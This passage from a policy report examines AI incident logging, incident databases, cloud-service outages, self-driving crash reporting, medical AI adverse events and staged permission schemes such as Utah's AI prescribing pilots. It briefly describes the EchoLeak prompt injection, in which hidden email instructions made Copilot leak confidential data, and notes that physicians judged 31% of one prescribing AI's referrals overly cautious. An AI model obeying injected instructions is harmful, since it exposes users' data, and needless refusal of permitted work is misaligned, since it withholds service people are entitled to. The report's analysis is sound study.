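| Activity | Relevant logs, with private details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of each component, with times and the model's written reasoning |
| System | Exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, and links to public documentation | Training methods, test results and a log of changes between versions |
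| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, the tool's state before and after, and any errors |

Investigators could use these records to try to reproduce the failure. The model's written reasoning may also help, but it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the sensitive material matters. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Public notices describe the attack but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. These two causes suggest different fixes, and outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft's fix addressed the actual cause.

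Keeping complete logs also puts users' privacy at risk. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some business customers. If a user discovered a mistaken payment after six weeks, the log might no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it relies on developers knowing in advance which uses are risky.

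### Do entries lead to repairs?

There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer changing a system because of an entry in one of these databases. McGregor's review of the AI Incident Database's achievements mentions press coverage, research, and influence on the OECD's reporting framework and international standards. It also says the project has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems, but names no product that changed as a result.

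Known repairs usually came about without the databases. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak after the researchers who found it told the company. Toyooka suspended its bus service on the day of the crash, five days before the date on the AI Incident Database report. Some engineers may have learned from database entries without saying so publicly, but reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System are known to have led to a repainted runway marking and a corrected chart.

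The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which critics say limits what anyone can learn from it about failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) discusses this criticism and instead uses the database to study who takes or is given responsibility after harm. Turri and Dzombak proposed an anonymous channel through which engineers could describe failures first-hand. Four years later, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) still recommended one, along with a compulsory federal database and a register of AI systems compiled before incidents occur.

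McGregor largely accepts that the databases have not done enough, but blames the lack of shared data. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a candid written account of a failure could help someone sue them. McGregor therefore suggests that companies collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, and that governments begin with security incidents, on which companies already cooperate. McGregor also told Bloomberg Government, in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, that without good official statistics, the public will blame responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible one.

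This reply explains why the entries lack engineering detail, but it does not show that they improve engineering. Private records would probably be more useful to the company that keeps them, but its competitors could still repeat the mistake. Aviation's waiver of penalties would also be harder to copy, because a regulator's promise not to punish an AI company would not stop an injured customer from suing it.

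## Failure records of deployed systems: cloud services, cars and medical devices

Companies that run AI services and fleets of cars have much of what the public databases lack. They know how much people use their systems, their equipment logs many failures automatically, and their engineers can investigate the causes. Outsiders learn only what the companies choose to publish or what a regulator makes them hand over.

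### Incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services

Microsoft runs OpenAI's GPT models for its cloud customers and records each incident's cause, the engineers' discussion and the remedy in a ticket. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. The team, which included Microsoft staff and interns, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative-AI services and the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. To study causes, they read a smaller set by hand, choosing only serious incidents with a detailed explanation. They withheld the exact numbers under company policy.

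| Cause | Share of serious incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty processors make a model produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code | 21.5% | The service accepts a badly formatted file of training data |
| Customers' use | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overload the service |
| Operating mistakes | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

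Infrastructure was the most common cause but accounted for only about a quarter of the incidents. None of the five categories of cause covers a fault in what a model had learned. In 85.5% of cases the main symptom was a slow or unavailable service or a failed deployment. In the other 14.5%, the model gave poor answers or a content filter malfunctioned.

The study is much better evidence about outages than about errors, and these proportions don't show how often the models were wrong. An incident normally counted as serious because it disrupted the service for many customers, and a wrong answer to one customer would rarely qualify.

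Most remedies were standard practice for large websites. Engineers returned to an earlier version in 15.2% of cases, changed settings in 13.0%, and added, restarted or switched equipment in 12.1%. They changed the code in only 7.6%, although bugs had caused 21.5%, because their first aim was to get the service working again. Retraining is not among the categories of remedy, so the difficulty of repairing a model by retraining it, which worries sceptics, had little bearing on how engineers ended these outages.

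### What the monitors missed

| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

A monitor is a program that raises an alarm when, for example, more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It can easily count failed calls, but it counts a fluent wrong answer as a success. Chen and colleagues found that users often had to report bad answers themselves. Part of this gap in detection is also because the services were new. 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones for other kinds of service.

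By these averages, incidents in generative-AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, which does not match its averages. The gap appeared for every type of remedy. One reason is that the same symptom can have very different causes. For example, gibberish might come from a broken processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's mistake.

Incidents with a troubleshooting guide, which works much like a checklist, ended sooner than those without one. But engineers write guides for problems they have seen before, and those are probably easier to solve anyway.

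Ordinary operations practice therefore deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of AI reliability. Spare capacity, checks on settings and a quick way to restore the previous version address common causes of failure, and two items in Google's ML Test Score cover similar practices. Dealing with wrong answers requires additional measures, such as an easy way for users to complain and regular human review of a sample of answers.

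Incidents rose almost tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. The study does not give the number of requests Microsoft handled, so readers can't tell whether the service became less reliable or just busier. The data are also nearly three years old, and monitoring may have improved as the services matured.

### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving two kinds of automation. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a person must keep watching the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

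The order names the companies that must report, currently 106 manufacturers and operators. The deadline runs from the moment a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the account. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these rules:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 | Deadline |
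|---|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Other damage above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of next month |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of next month |

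Earlier versions were stricter. They gave companies one day to report some crashes and required operators of automated vehicles to report even trivial contact. The first amendment, in August 2021, changed only the method of filing, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting*. The third amendment changed what companies must report, and NHTSA expects it to cut their paperwork from about 31,000 hours a year to 19,000.

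NHTSA's reporting system is almost the reverse of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Reporting is compulsory, the reports go to the body that can demand a recall, and a company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA has also declined to collect reports of near misses. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a reply to public comments, says that reporting events without an impact would add to companies' work.

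Mandatory reporting works better for driverless cars than it would for pilots because the car's sensors record a crash whether or not anyone wants to admit it. Most Level 2 cars, however, belong to private owners, and some send little data back to the manufacturer, which may never learn that the driver-assistance system was on during a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data links may therefore report more crashes than one without them.

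### Why crash reports need miles

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so crash rates can't be calculated from its reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, asked the agency to require standard mileage figures. NHTSA replied that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to score performance, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also said that collecting mileage would add to the reporting burden. This last argument is weak, because a monthly total for each city would take little effort compared with the two hours NHTSA allows for each crash report.

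Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, show how much work the reports need even when mileage is available. They started with every report on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads, with the automation on and a usable description | 736 |
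| Serious enough that a reasonable person might have told the police | 159 |
| Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Waymo vehicles with no human driver | 64 |

The same method left 50 crashes for Cruise, a rival company that stopped its driverless service in 2023. Cruise's mileage is not available in a comparable form, so Teoh and colleagues could not tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

By their estimate, 78% of the 736 crashes were too minor for most people to report to the police. Under the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to report many crashes of this kind, so a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had improved.

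### California's disengagement reports

For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to publish an annual count of disengagements, along with the miles driven. A disengagement was an occasion when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

Companies could influence the disengagement count. A cautious test driver who takes over early makes the road safer but worsens the company's figures. A company could improve its figures by testing on easier roads, or by deciding that a takeover had not been necessary. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 206 miles per disengagement for 2018. For 2019 it reported 18,050, based on only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, which put it ahead of Waymo's 13,219. Baidu's cars may well have improved, but the nearly 90-fold gain in one year was probably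 due partly to where they drove or what the company counted. Waymo and Cruise both criticised the measure in early 2020.

A disengagement is often a near miss, and engineers can learn a lot from one. Publishing the totals as a ranking gave companies a reason to keep theirs low. The measure is also useless for driverless cars, which have nobody on board to take over.

### Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

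Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which makes it the only operator that researchers can compare well with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues compared its crashes with police records from the areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where people drove about 222 billion miles in the same years. Waymo's own comparison now runs to June 2026 and includes Atlanta. Neither comparison covers freeways.

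| Source and driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | Crash that people would probably report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| | Crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
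| | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| | Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals for Waymo's figures are approximate, based on its crash counts and treating the human rate as exact. They account only for random variation, not for mistakes in choosing the human benchmark. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

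IIHS paid for the first study, a preprint, and Waymo produced the second. IIHS's members are car insurers, who benefit from accurate crash rates, whereas Waymo has an interest in low ones. Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo reported. But for Waymo's true crash rate to be as high as the human rate in the IIHS study, the company would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold.

Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate is 2.5 times higher than the IIHS estimate. One reason is that Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time. But Waymo counts more injuries against its own cars too, and the two estimated reductions are almost the same. Even the least favourable combination, Waymo's higher rate for its own cars and the lower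 IIHS rate for humans, gives a reduction of 55%.

Insurance claims are a third source of evidence, and they don't depend on police records. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models. Waymo was involved in this study too.

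The benefit varies by crash type and city. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often than human-driven ones, and that reduction could be due to chance. Only three crashes involved cyclists, so Waymo's true rate of cyclist crashes could be anything from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. In Austin, Waymo's cars had two crashes, about as many as human drivers would have had over the same distance.

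### Objections to the comparison

Some critics of the comparison point out that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a driverless service safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic. Both positions are reasonable, but the figures don't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

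Differences in the roads driven are harder to correct for. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Correcting for this would require mileage by speed limit, which nobody had. The study's San Francisco area also includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Waymo's own benchmark adjusts for district but not for time of day.

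Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars had nobody inside. Waymo points out that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. Empty seats therefore can't explain most of the difference.

Robotaxis could still increase the total number of crashes if they add traffic. If Waymo's cars cause injury crashes at 18% of the human rate, the total falls only if more than 18 of every 100 miles they drive replace miles that people would have driven. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a train journey adds to the risk of crashes on the road. Waymo is therefore mistaken in claiming that it would have to increase all driving by more than 80% to cancel its benefit.

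Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. It has driven close to the 275 million miles that the 3/*n* rule requires, but the rule assumes no deaths and a system that never changes.

### Changes from one version to the next

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, arguing that most of the miles are recent and that dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. This is sensible for measuring the overall effect, but it means readers can't compare versions, which would best test the sceptics' view of retraining.

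According to IIHS, Waymo had 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, a fall of about a third. With only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the true change could be anywhere from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. The mix of cities also changed. The yearly figures show no sign of the jump in failures that sceptics would expect after updates, but they would not reveal a bad version that Waymo replaced within weeks.

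None of these studies tests whether reporting made the cars safer. NHTSA's order took effect for all the named companies at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Waymo would presumably have investigated its own crashes anyway. No study appears to link a fall in crash rates to the order. The best evidence that reports lead to repairs comes from individual recalls.

### Recalls after reported events

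In the United States, correcting a safety defect counts as a recall even if the manufacturer only sends out new software. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had misjudged how a vehicle in that position would move. Waymo told NHTSA, updated its whole fleet by mid-January and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February 2024.

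The two collisions resemble the events near Dulles in 1974, when two crews misunderstood the same clearance. Copies of the same software are even more likely than people to repeat a mistake, but a company can correct every copy within weeks, faster than any airline could retrain all its pilots.

A second recall followed a longer investigation, which NHTSA opened in May 2024 after a series of incidents that included collisions with gates and chains. Waymo had reported some of these incidents under the order. It installed new software across its fleet by the end of that year and filed a recall covering about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025. The reports helped the regulator see that separate minor crashes had something in common.

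The order missed a third problem. In late 2025, a school district in Austin found from its bus cameras that Waymo cars were illegally passing buses stopped for children. The cars hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report under the order. Waymo updated its software and recalled about 3,000 vehicles, but the district went on recording violations after the update. This is a strong argument for collecting near misses and for continuing to count them after a repair.

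The same issue arose for Level 2 systems when Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add warnings meant to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed.

Regulators can also write general rules in response to repeated incidents. According to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026), the US government is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA separately plans to turn its reporting order, which expires in 2028, into a regulation. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the current data system "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

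### Adverse-event reports on medical AI

Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA has long published these reports in a database called MAUDE.

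Few of the reports concern AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found fewer than 1,000 reports for the more than 800 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports, and most devices had none. Without a count of uses, nobody can tell whether those devices work well, sit idle or make mistakes that go unnoticed.

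Medical device reports often don't make clear whether AI contributed to the event. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI and found too little information in another 148 to tell.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, so the algorithm was often not the first thing to go wrong. Only 7% involved how people used a device, but these events were about four times as likely to harm a patient. Investigating only the model would miss both kinds of problem.

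A gradual loss of accuracy rarely leads to a report, because no single event reveals it. Suppose a hospital's X-rays include 500 fractures a year, and its model finds 90% of them. After the hospital changes its scanners, the model finds only 85%, so it misses 75 fractures a year instead of 50, or about one more every two weeks. Each miss looks like the ones everyone already expected. A radiologist who catches the fracture will probably just correct the reading, as hospital staff do with other near misses. Even someone who counted every miss would need roughly a year of data to be reasonably sure that the increase was not due to chance.

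The hospital could find the problem by regularly comparing the model's readings with confirmed diagnoses. No adverse-event system can replace this routine measurement. Babic and colleagues likewise conclude that the FDA's database is poorly suited to problems that arise when a device is used on patients or in conditions unlike those in its training data.

### Exposure, detection and repair compared

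| | Cloud services | Driverless cars | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Operators can count requests, but Microsoft's study gives no total | Waymo publishes miles; NHTSA does not require them | FDA reports include no count of patients or uses |
| Detection | Monitors catch outages well and wrong answers badly | Sensors record crashes; the order leaves out near misses | Someone has to suspect the device |
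| Repair | Operators restore an old version, change settings or add capacity | Companies update the whole fleet, sometimes after a recall | Manufacturers correct the device; hospitals can restrict its use |

Driverless cars have the most informative failure record, mainly because crashes are hard to overlook and companies can easily count the miles driven. Cloud operators have better usage data than any carmaker, but request counts are of little use for measuring wrong answers until someone checks a sample. Neither failure counts nor usage counts are public for medical AI, although a hospital that stores its images and later diagnoses could calculate both for its own patients.

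A cloud operator or a robotaxi company controls every copy of its software, so it can correct or introduce a fault everywhere at once. A hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix a fault, and can only restrict how it uses the model in the meantime.

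## Widening permission in steps and raising requirements over time

Under stepwise permission, a system may be used more widely only after it has performed acceptably in narrower use. A complete rule sets a starting scope, a measured condition for widening it and a condition for narrowing it again.

Starting small can reveal common faults before they affect many patients or passengers. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 200. Among the first 500 patients, there is a 92% chance that it harms somebody, and the expected number of injuries is 2.5. Starting with 100,000 patients would raise the expected number to 500. Small stages are much worse at exposing rare faults. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500.

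### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 a start-up called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The state normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules temporarily. Adults with mild to moderate acne answer a questionnaire and photograph their faces, and the AI chooses from a list of treatments that go on the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's own version of them:

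| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | Not given |

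Reports differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, so that stage would end at about the 600th patient.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It also has to send the state monthly reports, but ABC News mentions no result that would bring back advance approval for every patient.

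### What 100 or 500 good results would establish

By the 3/*n* rule, 100 prescriptions without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. With 500, the limit falls to 0.6%, which would still allow 60 errors among the next 10,000 patients. That many errors may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin but would be far too many for a drug that could kill.

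The pilot allows some errors, though, and 100 cases are enough to catch a very poor system but too few to reliably tell a slightly inadequate one from a good one. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of reaching the target of 95 out of 100 by luck. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96% would still have a 21% chance of missing the target.

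The AI and a physician can also agree and both be wrong, because a physician looking at the same photographs may make the same mistake. In the first stage, no patient receives a prescription that the physicians rejected, so a lack of serious adverse events reflects the safety of the AI and physicians together, but in the second stage the AI prescribes alone. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, so the first stage could end before anyone knows whether the treatments helped.

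The total can hide a weakness in a small group, as it did for model B, the X-ray model that failed on portable images. If five of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the AI makes no mistakes on those five, its true error rate for patients with dark skin could still be as high as 45%. Requiring a minimum number of patients from each group would help more than lengthening the stage.

In the third stage, a 10% sample would miss a single bad prescription nine times out of ten. With 22 bad prescriptions, the chance of catching at least one would reach 90%. The rule that a physician reviews every reported side effect is therefore more valuable than the sample, at least for harm that patients notice.

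KSL reports that Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says the company tested over 10,000 cases beforehand and that the pilot is "just a chance to do it live". Testing 10,000 cases can measure how often the AI agrees with clinicians far more precisely than testing 100, but it doesn't show how the treatment turned out unless the company followed those patients. Fadul also hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. A good record with adults would be weak evidence for that step, since teenagers may have different acne and answer the questions differently.

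### Utah's pilots for repeat prescriptions

Utah's older pilot of AI prescribing, run by Doctronic under an agreement signed with the state in January 2026, lets an AI renew prescriptions that a doctor has written. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which physicians review a sample of about 10%. Checking each class separately is a sensible way to stop good results with blood-pressure drugs from counting as evidence about antidepressants.

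After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first stage (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. The agreement rate is therefore 91% or 97%, depending on how the company counts cases where the physicians differed, and a rule for advancing to the next stage should specify the counting method in advance.

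The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a clinician. Physicians judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more would make the service more useful, but the additional approvals would be the borderline cases, and the AI has no record of approving those correctly. The count of 250 should restart after such a change.

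Another company, Legion, has permission to renew some psychiatric drugs under stricter thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, each of which a physician checks in advance, and over 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's figures would fail this test by either method of counting. Nolla needs only 95%, which is odd because its AI starts new treatments, although a mistaken acne cream is usually less dangerous than a mistaken psychiatric drug.

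In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), let the pilot continue, and later set up a joint working group with the board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written about three months into the pilot, says nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also says there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because the state had planned to measure most of them in later stages.

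Doctronic's slow progress suggests that the steps are more than a formality. But it may just reflect a shortage of patients, since 250 renewals in each class of drug is a lot for a new service.

### Driving permits and device updates

Regulators of cars and medical devices use stepwise permission too, but few of their conditions for moving on are as explicit as Utah's.

| Rule | Starting scope | Condition for moving on | Reversals |
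|---|---|---|---|
| California driving permits | Tests with a person at the wheel | The company documents that the car can drive itself and applies for a permit for driverless tests, then for public use | Pony.ai in 2021, Cruise in 2023 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Keeping in lane at up to 60 km/h on motorway-like roads | Governments amend the regulation, then a national authority approves each type of car | No known withdrawal for safety reasons |
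| US change plans for medical AI | The version of the device that the FDA has authorised | Each update passes tests that the FDA agreed to beforehand | No known withdrawal of a plan |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Pony.ai a permit for driverless tests in May 2021 and suspended it six months later, after one of the company's cars hit a road divider and a sign, injuring nobody. The case shows that the state will reverse a step after a minor crash.

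For years the state set no minimum distance for each stage. In 2025 it proposed 50,000 miles of testing for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. These minimums are useful for keeping out companies with almost no experience, but they prove little about safety. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would be consistent with a rate of 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study of Waymo. A company would need about 740,000 crash-free miles to show that its cars crash no more often than human drivers.

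Another state body, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies can charge passengers. In August 2023 it allowed Waymo and Cruise to run paid services throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of the city's fire department, which had complained that driverless cars got in its crews' way. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. Eight days after the vote, the Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The vote is a good example for critics who say that steps often follow pressure instead of evidence, although Waymo's later record suggests that the decision was right in its case.

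UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The original version, in force from January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. In June 2022 governments agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. When they voted, Honda had leased about 100 cars with such a system in Japan, and Mercedes had been selling one in Germany for about a month, so they can't have had much experience at the lower speed to go on.

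More experience at 60 km/h might not have helped much. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 130 km/h needs (130/60)² ≈ 4.7 times the braking distance it needs at 60 km/h, and its sensors have to recognise a lost tyre or a stationary van from much further away. A car could have a perfect record in traffic jams with sensors that are inadequate at motorway speed. The safeguard is the approval of each type of car. Mercedes was cautious about using the new limit and obtained approval for 95 km/h in Germany only in December 2024.

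A newer UN draft covers automated driving in general. It would require a safety case from manufacturers for the conditions they choose, instead of raising one speed limit at a time. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their cars in service and report on them. A UN working group endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the main forum on vehicle rules. Monitoring would provide the evidence that was missing in 2022, if the authorities make wider approval depend on it.

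The FDA's approach deals more directly with retraining. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can release updates that follow the plan without applying again, but the updates can't give the device a new purpose.

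The makers of model B could submit a plan to add portable images, retrain, and release the new version only if it misreads at most 10% of portable images and at most 0.5% of fixed-scanner images. The retrained version described earlier fixed most of the portable errors but misread ten of 950 fixed-scanner images, so it would fail the second condition and not be released. Such a plan addresses the sceptics' worry that repairs cause new faults well, as long as it lists the groups in which those faults appear.

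### Euro NCAP's rising requirements

Requirements that tighten over time apply to everyone, whatever their record. Euro NCAP, a European body that crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars, has been raising its requirements since 1997. It has added tests of how well cars protect children and pedestrians, and later tests of equipment such as automatic emergency braking. From 2026 it plans to revise the rating every three years.

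The Fiat Punto shows how much the requirements have risen. It earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling much the same design. Buyers could by then get much safer cars, though the Punto itself had not become more dangerous.

Cars that do well in the tests also tend to protect people better in real crashes. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall compared crashes in Sweden in 2010 and found that the risk of death was 68% lower (±32 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of death or serious injury was 23% lower (±8 points). Some of the difference may come from other factors, such as the cars' age and who drives them. Still, if manufacturers had only been fitting their cars to the test, the ratings would be poor predictors of injury in real crashes.

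The clearest example of fitting comes from an American crash test. In 2012 IIHS began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well. Drivers were better protected than before, but most of the improvement was limited to the side that had been tested.

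Developers of learned models can fit a test even more closely, because they can train on examples that resemble it. Suppose a regulator raises the pass mark for X-ray models from 95% to 98%. Model B's developers could reach it by adding training images from the portable scanner used in the test set, but the model might still fail on every other portable scanner. IIHS addressed a similar problem by adding a passenger-side test. Rather than only raising the pass mark, a regulator of learned models should likewise change the test cases at each revision and keep them private.

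### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written staged standards for themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each policy names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company should have in place once a model has those abilities.

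These thresholds work in the opposite direction from Utah's. Nolla has to show that its AI performs well before the AI gets more freedom, so if the tests are poor or too few, the AI's freedom doesn't increase. A frontier developer has to tighten its safeguards when there is evidence of a dangerous ability, so poor tests can leave its existing safeguards in place. Anthropic corrected for this in May 2025, when it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold, because it could not rule that out.

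The companies also revise the thresholds themselves. About a week before that decision, Anthropic narrowed the stricter security standard so that it no longer had to protect against some sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Some revisions are reasonable, since the companies wrote their first policies before anyone knew much about how to test for these abilities. But when a company changes a requirement days before it applies, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it did so partly for convenience. Euro NCAP is less open to this suspicion because it publishes its new requirements well in advance and doesn't sell cars.

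It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, extensive access to judge this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Utah's count of disagreements between an AI and a physician is much easier to check.

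### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's objections

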